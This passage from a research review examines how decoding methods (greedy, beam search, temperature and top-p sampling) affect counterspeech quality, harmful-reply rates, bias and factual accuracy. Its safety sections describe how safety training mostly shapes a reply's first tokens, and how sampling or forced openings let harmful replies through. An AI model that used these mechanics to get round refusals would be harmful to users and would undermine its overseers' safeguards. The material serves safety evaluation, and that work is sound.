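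Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues trace the vagueness partly to training. In 200 GPT-2 replies from the 2022 study, the model tended to concentrate its attention on a few words of the text, such as "migrant", in the replies that annotators had found vague (evenly spread attention correlated with specificity at 0.42). Training the model to spread its attention raised the specificity of beam-search replies about unfamiliar targets from 2.10 to 2.29, about the same gain that Tekiroğlu and colleagues got from switching to a sampler.

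The better decoder also depends on where the model gets its facts. Chung and colleagues gave models sentences from news and Wikipedia articles to draw on. For a model designed to copy from its input, three experts rated beam search above top-k sampling for both suitability and informativeness. When the input already contains the specifics, a decoder that sticks to likely words can copy them.

### Do newer models have the same problem?

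The largest model that Tekiroğlu and colleagues tested had 355 million parameters, and people now use models hundreds of times larger that already follow instructions. The studies of newer models described below don't show whether the decoder still matters, because each uses a single decoding setting throughout. For example, *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs* (2024) combines a temperature of 1.2 with top-k, top-p and a strong repetition penalty, so its results don't show how much any of these settings, rather than the model, affected the replies.

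The closest thing to a comparison is *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), which varied temperature and top-p in simulated online conversations. Quality was highest at the lowest setting, variety was highest at the highest setting, and a temperature of 0.8 was the best compromise. But the study measured quality by how little the toxicity of the text varied. A low temperature scores well on that measure almost by definition, so the result is weak evidence about whether the text was good.

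Newer models still write generic replies. Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević found this in *Debunking with Dialogue?* when GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral answered conspiracy theories, even with prompts describing strategies from psychological research. Some models also decline to answer, according to *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024).

Safety instructions can add to the vagueness. *Is Safer Better?* (Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Mistral 7B with little or no safety training, which gave unsafe answers to 64 of 113 harmful prompts. The model replied to 227 posts based on messages from a white supremacist forum, with and without an instruction to be caring and respectful and to avoid harmful content. Seventeen volunteers rated 285 replies. On cogency, the amount and logic of the supporting arguments, replies averaged 3.04 with the instruction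 and 3.38 without it. Ratings of suitability, which covered politeness and respect, barely differed, and neither did an automatic harm score.

In one example, the model with the instruction calls the post harmful and unethical and ends by stressing the importance of a more just society. Without the instruction, it argues directly that civilisation depends on culture and cooperation. Phrases such as "it is important to" were more common with the instruction, but 41% of them came from replies without it.

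The instruction therefore made the replies weaker without making them noticeably less harmful. This result comes from one small model, and a prompt instruction is a much lighter safeguard than the safety training in most current models. The model was also unlikely to produce abuse on this task even without the instruction, so the result doesn't suggest that safeguards are useless elsewhere.

More specific prompts help more. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026) had recent models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer hateful posts in English, Spanish and Italian at a temperature of 0.01, which is nearly greedy decoding. Some prompts contained only the post. Others added human annotators' labels for the kind of accusation (such as criminality or being a drain on the economy) and how sweepingly the post applied it. Native speakers compared the replies that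 Ministral, the best model, gave to 25 posts in each language.

Specificity rose from 3.03 with the post alone to 4.31 with the labels in Spanish, and from 4.31 to 4.87 in English. Cogency in English also rose, from 3.24 to 4.36, while ratings for respectful tone stayed about the same. Replies from prompts that included the labels won 204 of the 225 votes for best reply. Replies from the post alone won 11, and those from prompts that added only a one-line statement of the stereotype won 10.

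Near-greedy decoding can therefore produce replies that people find specific, at least from a current model with a good prompt. The ratings aren't comparable with those from 2022, because the raters, questions and posts differed, but the result suggests that much of the vagueness of beam search in 2022 came from the models and the input they were given. Part of the gain also came from annotators, who had to identify each stereotype before the model could answer it.

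Other changes to the input have similar effects. According to *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025), adding examples and naming a strategy in the prompt made replies more novel and diverse while toxicity stayed low. In *Counter with Evidence!* (2026), 30 expert annotators preferred evidence-backed replies to those from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in 86% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the criterion.

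None of this shows that the replies are accurate. Damo and colleagues asked raters about "factuality", but defined it as the number of specific facts in a reply, so the invented figure of 16,938,000 Muslims would raise a reply's score.

The 2022 recipe of training a model on a few thousand pairs also looks worse now. Cima and colleagues compared 36 ways of producing replies with Llama-2-13B, some with further training on the same collection of counter-narratives or on Reddit conversations. Almost 4,800 online raters judged seven of these. The four that involved further training all did worse than the unmodified model on relevance, adequacy and persuasiveness, though raters found them more human-like. Their replies averaged 12 to 19 tokens, against 56 to 74 for the others, and 3% to 13% of them exceeded the toxicity threshold that Cima and colleagues had used to select the toxic comments.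 The raters never saw those toxic replies, because the study showed them only typical ones.

### Do specific replies work better on readers?

The argument for sampling in this task assumes that specific, varied replies do more good than generic ones, but the evidence on how readers respond is mixed. In Cima and colleagues' experiment, raters compared replies from a Llama-2 model given only the user's comment with replies from one also given the earlier conversation and the user's past comments. They judged the replies written with this context more adequate and more likely to persuade the user. But most ways of adding context gave no improvement, and the raters were guessing how someone else would react.

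In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) ran an experiment on 2,664 Twitter/X users who had posted hateful content, and tracked each user's behavior for two weeks. Some users got one of five prewritten replies, others got a reply that Llama 3 70B had tailored to their post, and a control group got no reply. Each reply either appealed to empathy or warned of the consequences of posting hate.

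Users in the control group later wrote an average of 9.07 hateful posts. The prewritten warning reduced this by about one post (p = 0.022), while the tailored warning made no difference. Tailored appeals to empathy did 2.8 percentage points worse than prewritten ones on the change in toxicity of users' posts (p = 0.048). Users who received the tailored appeals were also less likely than the control group to delete the original post.

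These effects are less certain than they look from the p-values. Bär and colleagues ran 12 tests, comparing four kinds of message with the control group on three outcomes. Only two tests gave a p-value below 0.05, one for a benefit and one for a harm. The tailored warning also did significantly worse than the prewritten one, but the difference was no longer significant when they controlled for whether users paid for a subscription (p = 0.107). The experiment is stronger evidence that tailoring failed to help than that it backfired.

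Even so, the only message that reduced hateful posting was very generic. Bär and colleagues suggest that users may recognise tailored text as machine-written and resent it, though they did not test this. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review, concludes that replies reduce hate in some studies and provoke more of it in others, depending on who speaks, which group is under attack and what strategy the reply uses. Replies may also matter most to bystanders, whose reactions Bär and colleagues did not measure.

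## Does sampling make harmful or biased output more likely?

In the hate-speech experiments, average toxicity differed little between decoders. But a low average can include an occasional very harmful reply, and such replies are where sampling and greedy decoding differ most. If each sampled reply to a request has a probability q of being harmful, and the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of k replies is harmful is

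$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

If q = 0.0001, one reply in 10,000 is harmful on average. The chance of at least one harmful reply is 9.5% in 1,000 independent replies, 63% in 10,000 and over 99% in 50,000.

Greedy decoding hides the risk of harmful sampled replies because it gives the same reply every time, apart from small hardware effects. If that reply is a refusal, a greedy test marks the request as safe, whether the chance of sampling a harmful reply is zero or one in a hundred. If the greedy reply is harmful, every user who sends that request gets it, while sampling would give some of them a refusal.

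Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million chance of harm each time. It produces one harmful reply a day on average. (Their footnote treats this as near-certainty of at least one a day, but the formula gives 63%. Some days have none and others have two or more.)

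### Refusals and the first few tokens

Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, sent 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Even a base model tends to finish a refusal once it has begun, because people rarely write that they cannot do something and then do it.

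They then compared the next-token distributions of aligned and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The distributions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, in which people don't start a harmful reply and then switch to a refusal, and to the rewards, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful reply that training could penalise.

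When a refusal is the most probable opening, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling sometimes picks another. Suppose refusals have a combined probability of 0.999, and one in five replies with a different opening is harmful. Each sample then has a 0.0002 probability of being harmful, and 10,000 samples have an 86% chance of including at least one harmful reply. A cutoff such as top-p at 0.95 would remove many of these rare openings. Changing the decoding settings can weaken refusals, which is one reason some systems decode the opening of a reply more cautiously than the rest.

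Newer training methods can suppress unsafe text further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, it suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. That should help when a reply starts badly, though the figure is based on the probabilities of unsafe tokens rather than how often sampled replies are harmful.

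### Ten thousand replies to the same request

Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful output is missed by testing a model with a single greedy reply. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no attempt to trick the model, to five small open models with safety training. For each request, they generated one greedy reply and 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1, or about three million samples per model. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted replies scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

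| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful reply to only one of 313 requests under greedy decoding, but repeated sampling eventually produced harmful replies to 56 of them. The ranking of the models also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

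The last column counts a request the same whether one of its 10,000 replies was harmful or 5,000 were, so it does not show how often the models reply harmfully. Hardly anyone sends the same request 10,000 times, so these figures are relevant to a service with very many users, not to one person's experience. Larger commercial models may behave differently from these five.

With this many replies, small errors by the judge can add up. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even for a model that never wrote anything harmful. But the judge's error rate on Olmo's replies can't have been above about one in 50,000, because that alone would have pushed Olmo's result past 17.9%. Errors at that rate can't explain the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge could still make more mistakes with some models than with others, for example on long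 replies that discuss a topic before declining to help.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. The probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it went from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. An estimate for one wording therefore does not reliably predict how often the model will reply harmfully when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

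Since 10,000 samples per request is expensive, Angell and colleagues devised a cheaper estimate based on importance sampling, an established method for rare events. They sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which produces harmful replies more often, and then correct for the difference:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{u(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here p is the probability of reply $x_i$ under the original model, u is its probability under the less safe version, and h is 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 replies drawn from the less safe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as probable under that version as under the original. The estimate is 0.2 / 2,000, or 0.0001. Drawing 500 replies from the original model would have given only a 5% chance of seeing even one harmful reply. The estimates generally matched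 those from 10,000 samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models.

They used these estimates to predict the worst case on new requests, with the same reasoning as for repeated replies. If one request in 1,000 has more than a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply, then 5,000 new requests have a more than 99% chance of including at least one such request. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted this worst-case risk well on the other 70%. However, all of those requests came from the same set of originals, so predicting what real users will send is harder.

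### Average harm and worst-case harm

Sampling can lower the average rate of harmful replies while increasing the number of requests that sometimes get one. Suppose greedy decoding gives harmful replies to five requests out of 100 and refuses the other 95. At a temperature of 1, the model gives harmful replies to the first five 60% of the time and to each of the other 95 only 1% of the time. The average rate falls from 5% to just under 4%. But if users send each request 100 times, about 65 of the 100 requests will produce at least one harmful reply, compared with five under greedy decoding.

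Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested 876 harmful prompts on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. A prompt "flipped" if its five replies at one temperature did not all get the same label.

| Share of prompts that flipped, by temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
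|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Flips became more common as the temperature rose, but full compliance was lowest (3.0% of replies) at a temperature of 1. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature replies may be too incoherent to help anyone. Sampling may also turn some compliant replies into refusals, as in the example above.

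A flip doesn't always mean that a model gave dangerous help. Across all 20 settings, 24.9% of prompts flipped at least once, but only 11.4% did so when Larsen counted partial help as refusal. Much of the instability also came from requests for copyrighted text. By his measure, 89% of those 112 requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Models seem least consistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

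Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labelled nine of those sets inconsistently because it was itself sampling, at its default temperature of 1.

Larsen also checked how often a single reply got the same label as the majority of five replies at the same temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the labels matched in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The higher agreement at temperature 0 makes greedy decoding attractive to testers, who want repeatable results. But the 98.7% measures agreement with other greedy replies, so it is little help in judging a service that samples.

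Results from other studies are mixed on whether sampling raises the average failure rate. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), a small Gemma model failed on 5.5% of replies at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. In a second experiment, with 90 prompts and four models, the failure rate barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 0.8 for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and the same Gemma model, but fell from about 8% to 3% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B.

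The five-point fall in GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate probably has little to do with harmful content, because Broadwater also counted gibberish as a failure. At temperature 0, 6.1% of the model's replies were gibberish, while harmful replies and failures to refuse together came to 1.7%. Even if all the harmful replies and failures to refuse had disappeared, most of the fall would have to come from a reduction in gibberish. Greedy decoding makes reasoning models prone to loops, which may partly explain the gibberish.

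The definition of failure also changes the comparison between models. At temperature 0, Gemma's failure rate was 4.3 times that of GPT-OSS-20B when only harmful replies counted, 11.4 times when failures to refuse counted too, and 2.5 times when gibberish counted as well. Broadwater multiplies such rates by the number of queries to predict incidents, for example 5,361 harmful replies from Gemma per 100,000 queries. That prediction holds only if users' requests resemble the test prompts, which all concern safety or security, unlike most real queries.

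Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned versions of two open models on ordinary instructions and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests they fulfilled at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. For the versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the average was always higher at 0.7, but the ranges overlapped, so a researcher who had trained only one version could have reached the opposite conclusion. For the versions of Mistral 7B, temperature made no visible difference. The tests at 0.7 also used min-p at 0.1, which excludes unlikely tokens, so they did not cover sampling from the full distribution.

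In one of their examples, a Llama version was asked for the meanest possible thing to say about Asian students. It rebuked the user for xenophobia in one run and called the students enemies and a threat to the nation in another.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, found a clearer rise in harmful replies from two small reasoning models they had trained to refuse harmful requests before starting to reason. These replies generally became more common as temperature, top-p or top-k increased, and temperature had the largest effect. The rise was sharpest on a benchmark of adversarial requests, which are harder to refuse than the plain requests used in most of these studies.

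Across these studies, a higher temperature raised the average rate of harmful replies in some small models and left it unchanged in others, and Larsen saw the least compliance at the highest temperature. Its effect on the worst case is more predictable, because more varied replies to a request give a rare harmful one more chances to appear.

### Toxic continuations

Researchers were testing models over many continuations before most people used chatbots. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced 100,000 sentence openings for measuring how often pretrained models, which had not been trained to refuse, produce toxic continuations without being asked to.

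*GLaM* (2021), a report on a large Google language model, used these prompts and found that the toxicity of a continuation closely tracked that of its prompt. The paper took this as a sign that models follow their prompts too strongly. But even when a prompt had low toxicity, at least one of its continuations was very likely to strike most readers as toxic. The paper warned that one toxic suggestion in 100 could be a serious problem for an application. At that rate, a user who saw 100 suggestions would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one toxic suggestion.

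### Fewer insults or smaller gaps between groups

Toxic text can harm anyone who reads it, while bias concerns how a model's text differs between groups of people. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied how sampling settings affect the amount of negative text and its distribution across groups. They gave two base models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, prompts that mentioned a gender, race, religion or sexual orientation, such as "The man worked as", and generated 100 sentences per prompt at each of many settings of temperature, top-k and top-p. Classifiers then marked sentences that had negative sentiment or showed low regard for the group.

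More varied text was more often negative. The correlation between diversity and negativity was above 0.83 on one set of prompts and above 0.90 on the other. But the gaps between groups shrank as the settings became less strict:

| Share of sentences with negative regard | Stricter setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, temperature: women | 15.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-2, temperature: men | 26.6% | 32.9% |
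| *Gap* | *11.0 points* | *4.8 points* |
| GPT-Neo, top-p: Christians | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-Neo, top-p: atheists | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| *Gap* | *23.4 points* | *10.6 points* |

The gaps shrank at looser settings because text about the better-treated group got worse faster. A developer who wants the least negative text would choose a strict setting. One who wants equal treatment might choose a loose setting, but it produces worse text about every group, so it is hard to call it fairer without saying what fairness is meant to achieve.

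Word counts support this explanation. As top-p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of negative words in GPT-Neo's sentences about Christians rose from 0.34% to 1.67%, and in those about atheists from 2.26% to 2.63%. With a small nucleus, the model can use only its most probable words, which were rarely negative for Christians and more often negative for atheists. A larger nucleus adds negative words for both groups, and the share rose more for Christians because it started lower.

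A low top-p can also make a stereotype more visible. At a top-p of 0.2, GPT-2 continued "the woman worked as a" with "prostitute for a year before she was arrested" and made the man a mechanic. At 0.8, the woman was a social worker and the man a lab technician. These are selected examples, and in others the higher setting produced the more harmful text. GPT-2 described a Muslim man as "a good muslim" at 0.1 and "a blasphemer and a hypocrite" at 0.7.

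Changing the decoding setting could change which group a model appeared to favour. With GPT-2 and top-p sampling, the apparently favoured group switched from Christians to Muslims at a p of about 0.65. Dhamala and colleagues therefore recommend that studies of bias report their decoding settings and test several. They found no sampler that was best overall, since with enough tuning each could reach roughly the same combination of quality, diversity and bias.

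Negative text is not always harmful. A sentence about a woman who lost her job in a recession has negative sentiment but insults nobody, and more varied stories will naturally include more misfortune. The regard classifier comes closer to measuring prejudice. On low-quality text, its correlation with human labels was 0.72, compared with 0.51 for sentiment.

### Pronouns in translation

Dhamala and colleagues tested only samplers. The clearest evidence that search can add bias comes from translation, where beam search tends to choose the more common gender. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured how often a German–English system wrote "she" or "her" where the human translation did. With sampling, the system matched 35% of the uses of "she" and 33% of the uses of "her". With beam search, it matched 4% and 2%. Beam search also replaced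 female pronouns with male ones more often, and never the reverse.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the decoder. Roberts and colleagues wanted both systems to have the same BLEU score, 16.2, but beam search scores much higher than sampling with the same model. They therefore trained the beam-search model for only a third of one pass through the data, while they fully trained the sampled model. A barely trained model may have learned little beyond which pronouns are common, so its failure to write "she" could be due to too little training as much as to beam search.

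Their comparison of fully trained models is fairer. Lower temperatures and beam search both shifted the pronouns towards whichever gender was more common in the training text. That was male in translations into English from German and French. It was female in translations into German, but only because the German word *sie* can mean "she", "they" or "you", which makes it very common. The shift in German has little to do with women, but it shows that beam search favours the more common pronouns rather than male ones in particular.

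The reason is the same as for the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Suppose 100 sentences each mention a different person whose gender is unclear, 60 of those people are men and 40 are women, and the model correctly gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4. Greedy decoding writes "he" 100 times, so it gets 60 people right and misgenders all 40 women. Sampling writes "he" about 60 times, and on average it gets 52 people right and misgenders 24 women and 24 men. Greedy decoding makes fewer mistakes in total, but all of them affect the smaller group.

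## Is deterministic decoding more accurate in medicine, code and other exacting work?

When a question has one right answer and the model's probabilities are accurate, greedy decoding is right at least as often as sampling, as in the pronoun example. The gap widens in work with many steps. Suppose a dosage calculation takes ten steps, and the model gives the correct step a probability of 0.95 each time. Greedy decoding gets all ten right, but sampling does so in about 60% of attempts.

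Greedy decoding also repeats a wrong first choice every time, so whether it is more accurate than sampling depends on how often the model's first choice is right. That varies with the task and the model.

### Eleven decoders on five medical tasks

*A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 decoders on five tasks: translating between German and English, summarising research articles, answering questions from students' flashcards, replying to health queries and captioning medical images. The study used 100 examples per task and open models of up to 14 billion parameters. It tested two models on captioning and four on each of the other tasks, for a total of 18 combinations of task and model.

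Their main measure was ROUGE, which scores how much of a text's wording matches a reference written by a person. One common version finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, then averages the share of each text it makes up. If the reference is "Take 5 mg twice a day with food", the output "Take 50 mg twice a day with food" scores 0.88, although it recommends ten times the dose. The correct output "5 mg with breakfast and dinner" scores 0.43.

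For dialogue, they also used MAUVE, which compares a whole collection of machine texts with a collection of human ones. It gives a score near one when the two collections are alike overall, so a reply doesn't have to match any particular reference. The table gives the results for the best model on each task. (DoLa, the one decoder here that is new, picks tokens by comparing the scores from the network's last layer with those from an earlier layer.)

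| Decoder | Translation (BLEU, 0 to 1) | Summaries (ROUGE) | Questions (ROUGE) | Dialogue (MAUVE) | Captions (ROUGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.442 | 0.225 | 0.384 | 0.914 | 0.173 |
| Beam search | 0.438 | 0.237 | 0.420 | 0.887 | 0.172 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.439 | 0.233 | 0.358 | 0.820 | 0.172 |
| Contrastive search | 0.443 | 0.231 | 0.385 | 0.938 | 0.172 |
| DoLa | 0.429 | 0.226 | 0.380 | 0.897 | 0.163 |
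| Temperature | 0.438 | 0.226 | 0.362 | 0.932 | 0.165 |
| Top-p | 0.442 | 0.222 | 0.335 | 0.931 | 0.159 |
| Top-k | 0.439 | 0.216 | 0.314 | 0.878 | 0.154 |
| Min-p | 0.442 | 0.227 | 0.365 | 0.925 | 0.176 |
| Eta | 0.439 | 0.218 | 0.297 | 0.916 | 0.155 |
| Typical | 0.442 | 0.222 | 0.338 | 0.908 | 0.158 |

Across all tasks and models, beam search had the best average rank, followed by contrastive search and diverse beam search. Top-p, eta and top-k had the worst average ranks. The three best-ranked methods were also the slowest.

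Overall, deterministic decoding had a median lead over sampling of only 0.0029 ROUGE, about a third of a word in a 100-word answer. The p-value was as low as 0.0003 because the lead was consistent. The test statistic implies that sampling came out ahead in at most four of the 18 combinations.

The question-answering column makes the difference look much larger than it usually was. There the five deterministic decoders averaged 0.385 and the six samplers 0.335, a gap 17 times the median. The model was MedAlpaca, which its developers had trained further on medical text, and Presacan and colleagues found that such models were more sensitive to the decoder than general ones. They suggest that training on a small specialised dataset makes a model's probabilities less reliable, though they did not test this. (Their list of selected models names BioMistral for this task instead of MedAlpaca, so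 one of the labels is probably wrong.)

Only five pairs of decoders differed significantly. Beam search beat top-p, top-k and eta, and diverse beam search beat top-k and eta. All the samplers except plain temperature sampling ran at a temperature of 1, but developers often combine top-p with a lower temperature. The poor results for top-p are therefore weak evidence of how it performs at a temperature of 0.3. Min-p, also at a temperature of 1, had the best average rank for summaries.

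### Why word overlap favours probable text

Scoring each output against a single reference favors decoders that choose probable words, even when other words are just as good. Suppose the five tokens A to E from earlier, with probabilities from 0.40 down to 0.08, are equally good continuations, and the person who wrote the reference chose among them with those probabilities. Greedy decoding always writes A, so it matches the reference 40% of the time, while a sampler matches it 27% of the time.

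This effect could explain the entire 0.0029 lead. Results on two other measures are consistent with this. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the meanings of two texts, varied across decoders by only about 0.2% of its average, against 2.9% for ROUGE. In dialogue, contrastive search and top-p scored higher than beam search on MAUVE, which doesn't reward matching a particular reference. But MAUVE was by far the least stable measure, varying by 16%, and 100 replies give only a rough picture of how a model writes.

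No clinician judged the outputs. Presacan and colleagues took their dialogue examples from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with a scoring rubric that medical professionals designed, but they compared the generated replies with physicians' replies instead of applying the rubric. They warn that the choice of decoder could lead to unsafe dosage recommendations or overly generic guidance, but their experiment measured neither.

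### Counting false names and dates

An older experiment measured factual errors more directly. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had five base models continue 16,000 prompts and checked the results against Wikipedia. They counted a name, date or similar item as an error if it did not appear in the relevant article. They also used a classifier to estimate how many continuations followed from a sentence in the article.

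| Model size (parameters) | Errors, greedy | Errors, top-p 0.9 | Supported by Wikipedia, greedy | Supported by Wikipedia, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.6% | 63.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 39.9% | 52.4% | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| 8.3 billion | 28.1% | 40.6% | 22.8% | 7.1% |
| 530 billion | 20.9% | 33.3% | 31.9% | 11.8% |

(These are the results for prompts that were themselves true. False prompts led to more errors with both decoders.)

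At every model size, the error rate was 12 to 15 points higher with top-p than with greedy decoding. The 8.3-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding made fewer errors than a model 64 times its size with top-p.

Part of greedy decoding's advantage may come from the text containing fewer claims. Greedy decoding ended in a loop in 16% of the largest model's continuations, against 0.1% for top-p, and repeating a true sentence adds no new claims that could be false. After a prompt about lung cancer, for example, the model kept repeating one sentence about the number of new cases. The automatic measures are also imperfect, as their scores correlated at about 0.8 with the judgements of one of the researchers but at only about 0.47 with a majority vote that included two paid annotators.

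Lee and colleagues reasoned that randomness does more damage late in a sentence than at its start. "Samuel Witwer's father is" commits the model to nothing false, but "a Lutheran minister" is an invented fact about the actor. Their *factual-nucleus* sampler therefore lowers p as each sentence goes on:

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast p shrinks, and ω is the minimum value of p. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, p is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth. From the twelfth token on, p stays at 0.3, so only the top token can be chosen whenever its probability is at least 0.3. At the next full stop, p returns to 0.9.

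With these settings, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's error rate was 42.1%, close to the 39.9% for greedy decoding and well below the 52.4% for top-p. Loops fell from 33.1% under greedy decoding to 7.1%. At the same diversity, the sampler also made fewer errors than ordinary top-p with a lower fixed p. It works less well when a sentence begins with a fact, as in "In 1961, Barack Obama was born", because p is still high when the model generates the date.

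No decoder could remove errors the model had learned. With greedy decoding, the largest model attributed the novel behind a film to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. Further training on Wikipedia, with the article's title before every sentence and extra weight on the second half of each sentence, helped more than the choice of decoder. It reduced the largest model's error rate under top-p from 33.3% to 18.3%, below the original model's 20.9% with greedy decoding. Adding the factual-nucleus sampler reduced it to 14.5%.

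### One right answer or many

If greedy decoding and beam search do better because the model's most likely output is usually right, their advantage should shrink as the number of acceptable answers grows. Experiments mostly support this. Wiher and colleagues had people rate outputs from existing task-specific models on an eight-point scale, with 200 examples per decoder.

| Average human rating | Summaries | Dialogue |
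|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 5 | 5.24 | 4.50 |
| Greedy decoding | 3.67 | 4.66 |
| Top-k | 4.28 | 4.23 |
| Top-p | 3.98 | 3.91 |
| Pure sampling | 1.83 | 3.33 |

Beam search beat the samplers by a wide margin on summaries, where the article limits what the text can say, and by a small one on dialogue. In translation, which limits the output further, beam search scored 41.0 BLEU from German to English and top-p scored 29.4. For stories, the best deterministic output nearly always ranked below the worst sampled one. Greedy decoding is also deterministic but did worse than top-k and top-p on summaries, so beam search's advantage there came from searching for a more probable text.

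Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, found the same division in a general-purpose model. They compared eight deterministic decoders with six samplers, using each method's best setting for each task. With the base version of Llama-2-7B, beam search scored 17.2% on the GSM8K maths problems and 19.4% on short Python problems, against 13.0% and 14.8% for top-p. On news text, which a model can continue in many ways, top-p scored 95 out of 100 on MAUVE and beam search scored 41. On the tasks with few acceptable answers, the best sampler was plain temperature sampling, usually at 0.1 or 0.2, which is nearly greedy.

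Current language models still translate better with beam search. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) reports that a beam width of 5 consistently gave better translations than sampling at a temperature of 0.7, though it was significantly slower. Machine translation systems use narrow beams of about 3 to 5, according to *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026). Aboulalaâ writes that developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search.

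The gap between deterministic and stochastic decoding can be negligible even in translation. In the medical comparison, all 11 decoders scored between 0.429 and 0.443 BLEU with the best model, Qwen3-14B, and greedy decoding, top-p, min-p and typical sampling scored within 0.001 of each other.

### Model size and alignment training

Shi and colleagues repeated three of their tests on Llama-2 models of three sizes. For each model and task, they divided the standard deviation of the 14 decoders' scores by the average score, so a lower figure means the choice of decoder affects the score less.

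| Llama-2 model | Python problems | Maths problems | News text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 25.8% | 23.1% | 28.8% |
| 13B, base | 21.4% | 18.7% | 20.0% |
| 70B, base | 15.2% | 11.9% | 16.0% |
| 7B, aligned | 9.1% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| 13B, aligned | 2.7% | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| 70B, aligned | 3.7% | 2.3% | 6.0% |

They conclude that both size and alignment make the decoder less important. The conclusion about size depends on dividing the standard deviation by the average. On the maths problems, the base models' standard deviation doubled from 3.3 points at 7B to 6.7 points at 70B, but the ratio halved because their average rose from about 14% to 57%. The choice of decoder therefore affected more answers in the larger base model. In Lee and colleagues' results, the gap in error rates between greedy decoding and top-p stayed above 12 points up to 530 billion parameters, which also suggests that size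 alone doesn't close it.

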